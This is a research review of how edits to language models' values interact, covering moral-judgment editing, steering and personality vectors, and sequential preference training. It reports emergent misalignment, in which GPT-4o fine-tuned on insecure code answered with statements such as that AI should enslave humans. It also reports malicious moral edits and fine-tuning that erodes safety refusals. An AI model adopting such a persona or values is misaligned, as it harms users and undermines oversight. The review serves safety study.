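Value edits change the same weights as factual edits only under some methods. ROME and MEMIT change the same matrices whether the sentence is about a city or about lying. DPO may change every weight in the model, and steering vectors change none. Overlap in the inputs that trigger the edits and the outputs they change matters more than shared weights, since a few matrices can hold 10,000 facts if the keys are different enough.

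### Moral judgments with a subject

CounterMoral words moral judgments as much like facts as possible, with an action where a fact would have its subject. Ripa and Davies had GPT-4 write 30 broad actions, such as "Keeping promises", for each of four ethical theories: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and care ethics. GPT-4 then expanded each action into about ten specific ones. One edit changes what cheating on an exam illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity".

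The researchers edited GPT2-XL one judgment at a time, with five methods. Three of these leave the original weights unchanged. LoRA trains a separate addition to the weights, SERAC sends a prompt to a second model if the prompt resembles a stored edit, and IKE puts examples of the new judgment in the prompt. The researchers tested how far each edit spread by rewording the action ("bending the rules during an exam") or the verb ("showcases" instead of "demonstrates"). Scores run from 0 to 1.

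| Method | Edited sentence | Reworded action | Reworded verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

ROME scores low on reworded actions because it takes the key vector from the last token of the action. A reworded action produces a different key, which the edit may not reach. Changing the verb doesn't affect the key, because the verb comes later in the sentence. On the broad actions, ROME scored 0.47 for rewordings in Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, and 0.30 in the smaller GPT2-XL.

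Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA did better because moral reasoning is spread across more of a model's weights than facts are. A simpler explanation is that ROME ties an edit to particular words and LoRA does not. A ROME edit about the Eiffel Tower might also fail on a prompt that describes the tower without naming it. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to edit facts and moral judgments with the same methods and reword the test prompts for both in the same way.

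A single model can be edited to hold hundreds of new moral judgments. Ripa and Davies used MEMIT to make 300 edits at once for each ethical theory, and the average scores were 0.93 on the edited sentences, 0.26 on reworded actions and 0.80 on reworded verbs. These scores are close to ROME's with single edits. But each batch was applied to the original model, so the experiment could not test for forgetting or order dependence.

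The edits had tiny side effects on other actions. After an edit that makes "neglecting duties" demonstrate autonomy, other irresponsible acts should still be classed as irresponsible, and the average change in probability on such prompts was below 0.003 for every method. Ripa and Davies call this test limited. One limit is that a word with almost no probability before the edit can't lose much. In care ethics and virtue ethics, the original model also gave the conventional and new judgments nearly equal probabilities on average, so many of those edits may not have had to overturn a strong preference.

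A locality score counts any change outside an edit's target as a mistake. That is right for facts, because teaching a model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should not change where it places the Louvre. But a value edit that stayed perfectly local would have failed. A company that trains its assistant to admit mistakes wants it to do so with invoices, code and drug doses, including kinds of mistake that never appeared in training. Developers therefore need to distinguish the spread they want from the spread they don't, which a locality score can't do.

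### One edited scenario, many changed answers

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for this wider spread. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, contains 1,001 moral scenarios from ten datasets. In one, a student discussing a group project can either credit the other members or exaggerate their own part. Some edits change what the model would do in a scenario, and others change its judgment of an action. The researchers made a single edit, in either a benevolent or a malicious direction, then tested the model across many scenarios.

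A single edit shifted moral accuracy (the share of answers that match the benchmark's labels) well beyond the edited scenario. ROME and a form of fine-tuning generally had larger effects than prompt instructions. Judgments about justice and virtue were the easiest to edit, and those about duty were harder.

Oddly, ROME changed answers about unrelated scenarios here, though in CounterMoral it often failed to change the answer when an action was reworded. The models and questions differed. CounterMoral checks for one particular new word, while many BehaviorBench questions offer a choice between two answers. An edit could change many of these answers by making one reply more likely. Because the labels are balanced, a model that always picked the same option would score about 50%, so a fall towards 50% could reflect a bias towards answering "B" rather than a change in morals. A useful control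 would be to edit a non-moral question towards the same reply and check whether moral accuracy also changes.

Some of the benchmark's labels are debatable. In one scenario, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak, and the benchmark counts refusal as the good action. A lower moral accuracy score therefore doesn't always mean that a model's moral choices are worse.

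General ability hardly changed. Averaged over five malicious edits with ROME, Llama 3's score went from 62.2% to 61.8% on yes-or-no reading questions, from 33.0% to 33.5% on factual questions and from 85.2% to 84.6% on a test of logical inference. Its mathematics score stayed at about 99.6%, but that test is probably uninformative, because the score is implausibly high for an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 that had to answer with only a number.

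Huang and colleagues did not test a series of edits, but the pattern they found is nearly the reverse of the one in factual editing. Factual edits mostly stay local at first and damage general ability only after hundreds or thousands of updates. A single moral edit may change moral answers elsewhere while leaving exam scores unchanged, so a company that tracked only exam scores would miss the change.

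### Emergent misalignment

Experiments with insecure code give stronger evidence that a narrow edit can change a model's broad character. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that called for AI to enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

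The effect almost disappeared when the training prompts explained that the user wanted insecure code for a security class. The code was the same, so the flaws alone did not cause the effect. It seems to depend on what the code implied about its author, who is probably malicious if they secretly give unsafe code to a beginner, but not if they are helping a teacher.

The leading explanation is that pretraining gives a model internal representations of many kinds of character, and narrow fine-tuning can strengthen one of them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model's activations before and after such fine-tuning. They found a direction they called a "toxic persona" feature, which was especially active on text about morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in a normal model produced misaligned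 answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them.

Training a model to write bad code doesn't simply produce a well-behaved model that writes bad code, and a study of harmful medical advice suggests why. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, but to do so they had to penalise changes to its behaviour on other subjects. A broad change in behaviour reached a low loss with a smaller change to the weights, so training tended towards it when there was no penalty.

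If this explanation is right, many value edits may act through a few shared character features, and should interact more than edits to facts about separate subjects. That interaction could help, for example if training a model to be kind also made it more honest. But a company could also unintentionally change its assistant's values through training it didn't regard as a value edit, such as training on carelessly chosen code. Such a shift may be easy to reverse, since Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

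### Personality vectors added to the weights

Personality traits offer a more direct test of overlap, because researchers can edit several separately and then combine them. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) did this in *Personality Vector* with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 dialogues for each end of each trait, then subtracted the original weights from each copy to get ten task vectors.

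When vectors were added one at a time, the correlation between a vector's strength and the model's score on a personality questionnaire was above 0.9. With five vectors added together, one for each trait, the average correlation was only 0.58.

Part of this drop in correlation may come from the narrower range of strengths tested, rather than from interference. Single vectors ranged in strength from 0.1 to 2.0, but each vector in a combination ranged only from 0.1 to 0.4, because the model got worse at following instructions once the total exceeded 2. Smaller differences in strength are harder to detect against the same amount of noise, so the correlation would probably have fallen even without interference.

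The vectors did overlap, though. Sun and colleagues found cosine similarities above 0.3 across the ten vectors, even though the set includes opposites such as high and low extraversion, which should not push the weights in similar directions. They attribute the overlap to the fact that all the fine-tuning gave the model practice at expressing a personality in dialogue.

The results of subtracting vectors from the original model support this explanation. Subtracting the vector for low openness should make the model more open, but its openness score fell from 4.24 to 3.44 on a five-point scale. The researchers say that such subtraction raises scores, but their reported scores were below the original model's for all five traits, though only slightly for extraversion. The answers also began to include disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", which would be expected if subtraction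 had removed some of the shared conversational ability along with the trait.

Making the vectors sparser with a method called DaRE improved the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.65. DaRE randomly sets half of each vector's entries to zero and doubles the rest, which keeps the average change the same. If two vectors both change a given weight, there is only a one-in-four chance that both still change it afterward. Describing the desired personality in the prompt did better than any merging method, with a correlation of 0.83.

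### Why a second steering vector misfires

Steering vectors also interfere with each other. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested vectors for writing styles, such as a formal tone or frequent rhetorical questions, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Applying two style vectors at once lowered the average expression of each style by 15.7 to 40.1 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and the method. Even the smallest drop was more than a fifth of the average expression when each vector was applied alone.

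Several of their methods average the two vectors, which roughly halves the strength of each, so a weaker effect is expected. But methods that kept each vector at its usual strength still lost between 15.7 and 28.5 points. The output from these methods also became less coherent, scoring between 37 and 56 out of 100, below the researchers' minimum target of 75. One of these methods first made vectors at the same layer orthogonal, but this did not prevent the loss. With four styles at once, most methods produced little or no sign of them.

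Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *SYNC*, found similar problems with dispositions closer to values, including power-seeking and wealth-seeking. In Llama 3.1, the average of four vectors had almost no effect on behaviour. Applying each vector at its own layer recovered some of the effect, and the slope for power-seeking rose from 0.026 to 0.216 points per unit of steering strength. In a Mistral model, with vectors extracted in the same way, separate layers did worse than averaging for three of the four traits.

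Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, explain why a steering vector that works alone can fail when combined with others. They train a simple classifier to distinguish a model's activations on, for example, outgoing and reserved text, and use the direction that best separates them as the steering vector. They train it only on activations from the unsteered model. Another vector active at an earlier layer changes the activations in later layers, so the direction that separated the two kinds of text in the original model may no longer be the right one.

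Suppose that kindness lies along the direction $(1, 0)$ in the original model, and that steering for honesty at an earlier layer turns it to $(0.6, 0.8)$. (These numbers are invented.) Adding the old kindness vector $(1, 0)$ now has only 60% of the intended effect, and it also pushes the model's activations by 0.8 in a direction unrelated to kindness. The developer can restore the full effect by making the vector 1.67 times as strong, but this increases the unrelated push to 1.33 and disrupts the text more.

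Hoppe and colleagues saw both problems when they tried to make Llama 3 more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable. Traits are scored on a five-point scale, and higher perplexity means less natural text.

| Steering | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors fitted separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
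| Vectors fitted in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Their remedy, shown in the last row, is to fit the vectors one at a time and train each later classifier on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations that the earlier vectors have shifted by random amounts. A classifier can do well on the whole mixture only if its direction still works when the earlier vectors are active. The resulting vectors were much less correlated with one another.

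This remedy probably brings back order dependence. The second vector is fitted to account for the first, but not the reverse, so starting with a different trait would presumably give different vectors. Developers face the same trade-off with task vectors.

### When side effects are predictable

Combining traits doesn't always go badly. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao et al., 2026) extracted steering vectors for both ends of the Big Five traits in Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. Some of the vectors were strongly correlated. For example, the nervousness and carelessness vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.60, so steering towards one could be expected to affect the other.

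Steering towards nervousness at a strength of 2 raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points out of 100 and the carelessness score by only 15.4, about 18% as much. Judging by the angle between the two vectors, the side effect should have been far larger. If the vectors have similar lengths, this steering moves the activations as far in the careless direction as the carelessness vector would at a strength of 1.2, and a strength of only 1 was enough for that vector to raise the carelessness score from 2.8 to 83.8. As with task vectors, the angle is a poor guide to how much one edit will change the effect of another.

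Feng and colleagues also checked whether side effects add up, by steering towards inventiveness and nervousness together at a strength of 1.

| Steering | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive only | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous only | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

Inventiveness and nervousness were almost as strong together as they were separately. Inventiveness alone raised the carelessness score by 0.7 points and nervousness alone raised it by 7.7. Adding both increases to the baseline gives 11.2, which matches the score measured for the combination. In another test, varying compassion while steering towards extraversion at a fixed strength changed the extraversion score by at most 1.2 points.

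One likely reason the result differs from Hoppe and colleagues' is that Feng and colleagues add the vectors together at one layer, so no vector acts on activations that another has already changed at an earlier layer. They also chose easy pairs. The vectors for inventiveness and nervousness are nearly orthogonal, whereas those for calmness and dependability have a cosine similarity of 0.75. Calmness and dependability would be hard to test together anyway, because the unsteered model already scored 96.1 and 93.5 on them, near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to show either a gain or interference.

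Steering also had side effects on safety. Without it, the model gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of harmful requests in a standard test. Steering towards inventiveness raised the share to 29.8%, and steering towards its opposite, a preference for routine, lowered it to 20.5%. Differences of this size may be partly noise, but they suggest that a company could slightly weaken its assistant's refusals just by making it more creative.

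### Fewer edits, but more overlap

Each value edit is a long series of updates, so counting edits understates how many times the model is updated. A company might make only a dozen value edits over several years, far fewer than the thousands of factual edits that wrecked models. But if each took 500 training steps, the dozen would take 6,000, well within the range where some factual editing methods failed.

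Counting steps exaggerates the danger, though, because each training step is small and uses a gradient computed from the current weights. Pretraining takes hundreds of thousands of such steps and improves the model. The number of updates matters mostly when each one repeats or disturbs what earlier ones did, which depends on how much the edits overlap.

A disposition such as honesty has to work across a huge range of prompts, so edits to it probably more closely resemble factual edits whose keys overlap. The closest factual comparison is therefore the experiment that took keys from the end of the prompt, where overlap made nearly half of the edits fail after only 300. A dozen edits is far fewer than 300, and nothing in the research on factual edits suggests that so few would destroy a model's general ability.

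Interference between values could begin much sooner, since Subbiah et al. and Hoppe et al. found it with only two or three vectors. But they, like Sun et al., combined traits they wanted the model to show at the same time. When a company edits values in sequence, it trains the whole model on new preferences, and the later training can overwrite the earlier trait as well as compete with it.

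## What a later preference edit does to earlier preferences and to general ability

Bhandari and colleagues measured this overwriting in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They used DPO and LoRA to train it on one goal and then another, for four pairs of goals, each in both orders. Two of these pair helpfulness with harmlessness. One uses HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, and the other uses PKU-SafeRLHF, where the harmless response is often a refusal and the rejected one is clearly unsafe. The other two are verbosity with coherence, from the HelpSteer2 dataset, and instruction following with honesty, from UltraFeedback.

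### How much of the first edit survives

After each stage, the researchers scored the model on held-out comparisons using the reward margin:

$$r=\beta\,\log\frac{R_\theta}{R_0}$$

Here $R_\theta$ is the trained model's probability for the preferred response divided by its probability for the rejected one, and $R_0$ is the same ratio for the original Llama. A margin of zero means no change. DPO's reference model differs between the two stages, but the researchers always measured the margin against the original Llama, which makes the stages comparable. They set $\beta$ to 0.3, so a margin of 0.925 means that $R_\theta$ is about 22 times $R_0$.

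They also counted the share of comparisons with a positive margin, where 50% means no overall change. The table shows how training the model on the second goal affected the first.

| Order of training | Margin on first goal, before and after stage two | Share positive, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, then harmless (HH-RLHF) | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| Harmless, then helpful (HH-RLHF) | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
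| Verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| Coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| Helpful, then harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| Instruction following, then honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| Honesty, then instruction following | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

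On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training removed 68.8% of the helpfulness margin, while helpfulness training removed only 23.6% of the harmlessness margin. That suggests a strong order effect, but the two finished models were fairly similar:

| Training on HH-RLHF | Helpfulness margin | Harmlessness margin |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 0.731 | −0.362 |
| Harmless only | −0.508 | 0.925 |
| Sum of the two rows above | 0.223 | 0.563 |
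| Helpful, then harmless | 0.228 | 0.609 |
| Harmless, then helpful | 0.283 | 0.707 |

Harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.508 in the original model and by 0.503 in the model already trained to be helpful. So the helpfulness edit lost most of its effect to a side effect that harmlessness training has even without that edit. This is forgetting with very little interference. The percentages differ so much because harmlessness training has the larger side effect and because the gain it reduced was smaller.

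Training on harmlessness first gave slightly better scores on both goals, but the two orders differed by only 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points in the share of positive margins. Those differences could easily be chance, since each result comes from a single seed and 1,000 test comparisons.

Adding the separate effects also works fairly well for the other three pairs of goals. Across all eight runs, each of the 16 final margins was within 27% of the sum. This fits how DPO works, since every stage starts from the same loss however far earlier stages have moved the model. The model's behaviour may not add up as neatly, because the margin is an average over texts the researchers supplied rather than the model's own replies.

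Instruction following and honesty strengthened each other, but in this dataset they are almost the same goal. Training for instruction following alone gave 84.3% of the honesty comparisons a positive margin, slightly more than honesty training did (82.4%). The second stage therefore nearly repeated the first. It raised the share of positive margins by less than three points, so most of the large increase in margins came from comparisons that training had already improved.

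### Changes that an average hides

The mean helpfulness margin in the PKU-SafeRLHF results is misleading. It nearly doubled after harmlessness training, but the share of comparisons with a positive margin fell by ten percentage points. A minority of comparisons with very large gains must have raised the mean while many others got worse.

To track individual comparisons, Bhandari and colleagues used a second margin, the difference in average log-probability per token between the preferred and rejected responses, which keeps long responses from dominating. Even for instruction following and honesty, where the average margins rose sharply, the margin fell during the second stage in about a fifth of the comparisons on the first goal. When verbosity training followed coherence training, the average coherence margin rose very slightly, although the margin fell in 57% of the comparisons.

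The researchers then sorted the comparisons by their margin after the first stage and split them into four equal groups. When harmlessness followed helpfulness on HH-RLHF, helpfulness margins fell most in the highest group, by 0.093 on average, and did not fall in the lowest. With instruction following and honesty, the highest group gained the most in both orders. Scaling may explain part of this pattern, because the largest margins change most if a stage shrinks or stretches every margin by the same fraction.

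A company's assistant could become less honest about one subject, such as drug doses, while its average honesty score stays the same. To notice this, the company would have to keep its old test comparisons and check which results had changed.

### Why updates at right angles can still interfere

Bhandari and colleagues also looked for direct conflict between the goals. During the second stage, they compared the gradient for the current goal with the gradient for the earlier one. A cosine similarity of −1 would mean that the two gradients point in opposite directions. The average for each run fell between −0.007 and 0.028, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular on average. They concluded that direct opposition was probably not the main cause of the losses, and suggested indirect causes such as drift in the model's representations. They called the evidence suggestive.

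In a space with this many dimensions, however, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The cosine between them typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. The researchers trained 83,886,080 weights with LoRA, so for random directions that magnitude would be about 0.0001. The measured cosine of −0.007 is tiny, but its magnitude is still more than 60 times as large.

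Noise can also hide a real conflict. A gradient from a small batch of examples combines a signal shared by all batches for the same goal with noise specific to that batch. If the signal is a tenth of each gradient's length, the cosine between two batch gradients would be about a hundredth of the cosine between their signals, so a strong conflict of −0.7 would appear as −0.007. Comparing two batches for the same goal would show how serious this problem is. If their gradients were also nearly perpendicular, the test could not detect a conflict.

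The researchers' other check compared the weight change in the second stage with the LoRA weights at the end of the first. These cosines were also close to zero, but they are even less informative because the comparison was mostly with LoRA's random starting point. LoRA normally starts with one of its two thin matrices at zero and the other filled with random numbers. With the researchers' settings, the random numbers alone would have a length of about 48.9, and every set of first-stage weights had a length between 48.8 and 49.4. On HH-RLHF, the second stage moved the weights by about 9% of their length. If the first stage moved them equally far, a second stage that exactly reversed it would have produced a cosine of only about −0.09. Bhandari and colleagues treated this check as supporting evidence only.

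Interference can occur even when gradients are exactly perpendicular. As in the earlier two-weight example, a goal that the model has already met has no gradient to conflict with, and the damage comes from curvature. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) works out how this could happen during fine-tuning. It starts with random updates, which mostly miss the directions a value is sensitive to. If there are $d$ sensitive directions out of $n$, only about $d/n$ of a random update's squared length falls in them, or about 0.001% for 1,000 sensitive directions among 83.9 million.

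But training does not follow a straight line. After a short time $t$, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t)-\theta_0=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}Hg+O(t^3)$$

where $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and Hessian of the new training loss. Even if $g$ avoids the sensitive directions completely, $Hg$ may point into them.

Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, both at 0. The old goal is $y=0$, with loss $\frac{1}{2}y^2$, and the new training loss is $-x+xy$. At the start, the new gradient is $(-1,0)$, so training changes only $x$ and appears harmless. But as $x$ grows, the gradient gains a $y$ component, and training moves $y$ away from 0. After a short training time $t$, $x$ is about $t$, $y$ is about $-t^2/2$, and the loss on the old goal is about $t^4/8$, so doubling the training time makes that loss about 16 times as large.

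Springer and colleagues prove that the damage grows at least this fast when three conditions hold: the value depends on a few sharply curved directions, the new gradient starts out nearly perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the new loss bends the training path towards them. The proof covers only early training. They did not measure the bending in a language model, because the calculation requires too much compute.

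Their experiments instead scored how much the final weight change overlapped with the directions to which safe answers were sensitive. This score separated most of the datasets that damaged safety from those that did less harm under full fine-tuning, but showed no such clear relationship under LoRA, the method Bhandari and colleagues used. Curvature may therefore have caused the losses in the sequential DPO runs, but nobody has shown that it did.

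### Safety training that survived helpfulness training

Bhandari and colleagues scored fixed responses, while Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested what models do when they can act. Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which another model simulates the tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin but doesn't say by how much. Before safety training, one model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, but after the training it asked the user for the dose.

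Plaut used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and trained them by DPO with LoRA on half the tasks, for safety, for helpfulness or for both. Two evaluator models scored safety and helpfulness separately from 0 to 3 on the other half. To measure how much of the safety training lasted, Plaut used the ratio

$$\text{Persist}(S)=\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

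where $S,H$ means safety training followed by helpfulness training. The ratio is 1 if helpfulness training did no damage, and 0 if the model ended up no safer than one trained only for helpfulness. For example, if safety training alone gave a score of 2.5 and helpfulness training alone gave 1.5, a ratio of 0.84 would correspond to a score of 2.34. (These scores are invented.)

On average, 84% of the safety gain persisted at both $\beta$ settings Plaut tried. The figures for individual models ranged from 64% to slightly over 100%. In the opposite order, only 11% of the helpfulness gain persisted at one setting and 4% at the other.

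Both orders therefore produced models close to the one trained only for safety. Safety training had a large effect whether it came first or last, but helpfulness training had a small effect on a model already trained for safety. Plaut acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective, but doubts it. If it was, the 84% is little evidence of how durable safety is, because a weak second stage would leave almost any earlier edit intact. The models also had less to gain from helpfulness training, because before any of this training they scored between 2.2 and 2.7 for helpfulness but only between 1.4 and 1.7 for safety.

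Plaut also plotted the change in safety against the change in helpfulness for every trained model. The points fell roughly along one downward-sloping line, with an $R^2$ of 0.77, so the line accounts for 77% of the variation. The order of training affected where a model landed on the line, but neither changing the order nor training on both goals at once moved a model clearly above it.

The two goals don't have to conflict, because an agent can get full marks for both by using its tools to find out what is safe and then finishing the task. The training data contained agents that scored highly on both. Plaut had far fewer usable comparisons for the combined goal than for either goal alone, so the joint training may have failed for lack of data. Even so, the result shows that a company can't assume that retraining on everything together will remove a trade-off.

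### Why safety faded in an earlier experiment

Two years earlier, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) had found in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* that a model forgot safety training more easily than capability training. They used supervised fine-tuning on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, pairing each of three safety tasks with each of three capability tasks and training in both orders. In all nine pairs, the model forgot more when the safety task came first. On average, safety accuracy fell by 17.9 points after capability training, while capability accuracy fell by 3.8 points after safety training. In one of the worst cases, training on school science questions cut accuracy on questions about social bias from about 98% to 55%.

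The losses were also uneven. In one safety task, the model judged whether statements about various groups were toxic. After each kind of capability training, accuracy fell more than average for statements about Muslims. In the worst case, one group's loss was 10 points greater than the average.

The two experiments measured safety differently. Plaut measured whether an agent acted carefully. Two of Ung and colleagues' three safety tasks were quizzes with fixed answers, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", and the capability tasks then trained the model to give other fixed answers. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the model answering in the wrong format. Scores on the third safety task, which used free-form conversational replies, fell by at most 4.4 points.

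The later training differed too. Plaut's helpfulness data came from the same kinds of tasks as the safety data, and Plaut suggests that a safe agent may already have been close to a good solution for helpfulness. Questions about school science, by contrast, give a model no reason to keep recognising bias. Ung and colleagues also used supervised examples and a model with no earlier safety training, while Plaut used preference comparisons and models that their developers had already trained for safety. Since the experiments differ in all these ways, they can't show which difference matters most.

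Ung and colleagues attribute the forgetting to curvature in the first task's loss. When training on that task has finished, its gradient is close to zero, so a later weight change $\Delta\theta$ does damage of about $\frac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top H\Delta\theta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the first task's loss. The same change therefore does more damage when that loss curves more sharply. The loss curved much more sharply for two of the safety tasks than for the capability tasks, and curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting, though across only a handful of tasks.

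As in Plaut's work, harmlessness tends to prevail in other preference-training experiments. It did so on HH-RLHF and in *Sequential Preference Optimization* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *Sequential Preference Optimization* trained Llama 2 for helpfulness and then for harmlessness, on data with added contradictions such as harmless but unhelpful refusals. Plain sequential DPO drastically reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness.

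Lou and colleagues reduced the loss by changing the second stage. For each harmlessness comparison, their method measures how strongly the first stage, which trained for helpfulness, had favoured the preferred response. It trains harder on comparisons where the two goals agree and less on those where they conflict. The method doesn't need the old training data, only the earlier models' probabilities, which the developer can store.

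A judge model preferred the new method's answers to those from plain sequential DPO on about 80% of the helpfulness questions but only about 41% of the harmlessness questions, so at this size the method kept the model helpful but made it somewhat less harmless. When the edited model had 13 billion parameters, the judge preferred the new method's answers more often on both sets of questions.

### How far sequential training can stay from the joint optimum

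Better tuning of each stage may not be enough to fix these losses. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, studied DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning and compared the result with the best model for a weighted mix of the two losses:

$$\lambda L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

They proved that, for every weight $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, there are datasets for which the expected gap between the sequentially trained model and this optimum never shrinks to zero, however long each stage runs.

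For example, suppose both datasets contain a user asking for an opinion on a poem. The DPO data rank the frank reply above the flattering one, while the supervised data contain only the flattering one. A long supervised stage makes the flattering reply almost certain, no matter how long the DPO stage was. Training on the mix would instead strike a balance between the two replies that depends on $\lambda$. Extending both stages only makes the sequential model fit the supervised data more closely.

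The theorem shows that such datasets exist, not that every pair of datasets behaves this way. The proof simplifies the model to fixed features with one trainable layer on top, and it covers a preference stage followed by a supervised one. Two preference stages could plausibly have the same problem, but the proof doesn't cover them.

As a remedy, Fernando and colleagues propose alternating between the two losses during training. At each step, the algorithm picks the DPO loss with probability $\lambda$ and the supervised loss otherwise, so the average step follows the gradient of the mix. They prove that this converges to the chosen trade-off, and it avoids most of the extra memory needed to compute both losses at once. Compared with sequential training, it improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's MMLU scores by up to 3% and the share of its answers that a judge preferred by up to 31%.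 Like any alternating scheme, it requires both datasets at once.

A related theorem describes the opposite order. Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, start with a model that matches its supervised data perfectly and then apply reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from that model. In theory, the best model for the second stage is

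$$p_{\text{new}}(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{old}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. They prove that the supervised loss can't fall. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a model that already matches the data perfectly has the lowest possible loss, and any change can only make the loss worse or leave it the same.

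The formula is more useful for judging how large the loss might be. Suppose the old model gives two replies equal probability, and the reward is 1 for one reply and 0 for the other. With $\beta=1$, the supervised loss rises from 0.69 to 0.81. With $\beta=0.1$, it rises to 5.0, because the new model almost never gives the unrewarded reply. Some forgetting may be unavoidable when the reward favours some of the old replies over others, but the developer has considerable control over how much through the choice of $\beta$.

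### The cost in general ability

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures the alignment tax as the drop in a model's score on general tests from before safety training to after. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against assuming that some loss is unavoidable, because studies of the alignment tax measure such different things.

In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained two models by DPO on the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, using either all the comparisons or 5% of them. They averaged scores on five tests of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics. The table shows the changes in percentage points. Preference accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred response.

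| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, general ability | Llama 3.1 8B, preference accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B, general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | −5.42 | +8.67 | −1.49 |
| Random 5% | −1.08 | +7.00 | −0.70 |
| Selected 5% | −0.93 | +10.82 | −0.13 |

Llama lost more than three times as much as Qwen when trained on the same data, so the loss from a harmlessness edit depends on the model. Most of Llama's loss disappeared when Kim and colleagues simply used less data, and a random twentieth of the data still produced about four fifths of the gain in harmlessness. Choosing the comparisons carefully helped mainly by increasing the gain in harmlessness and by nearly eliminating Qwen's loss.

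The selection method avoids comparisons in which the two responses differ greatly in length, the wording resembles general training data, or the original model already strongly favours one response. To test the last criterion, Kim and colleagues divided the data into fifths by a risk score based on how strongly the model favoured either response. Training on the riskiest fifth lowered general ability by 3.48 points, compared with 0.08 for the safest, and taught the model less. Training has to change the weights a lot to reverse a strong preference for the wrong response, and strengthening an existing preference for the right one brings little benefit.

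This could make repeated edits for the same value harmful to the model's other preferences and abilities. After one round of kindness training, a model will already strongly favour the kind reply in many new comparisons, and training on those comparisons does the most harm and teaches the least. This is an extrapolation, because Kim and colleagues tested only one round. Their figures also can't show whether a dozen rounds would do twelve times as much harm as one.

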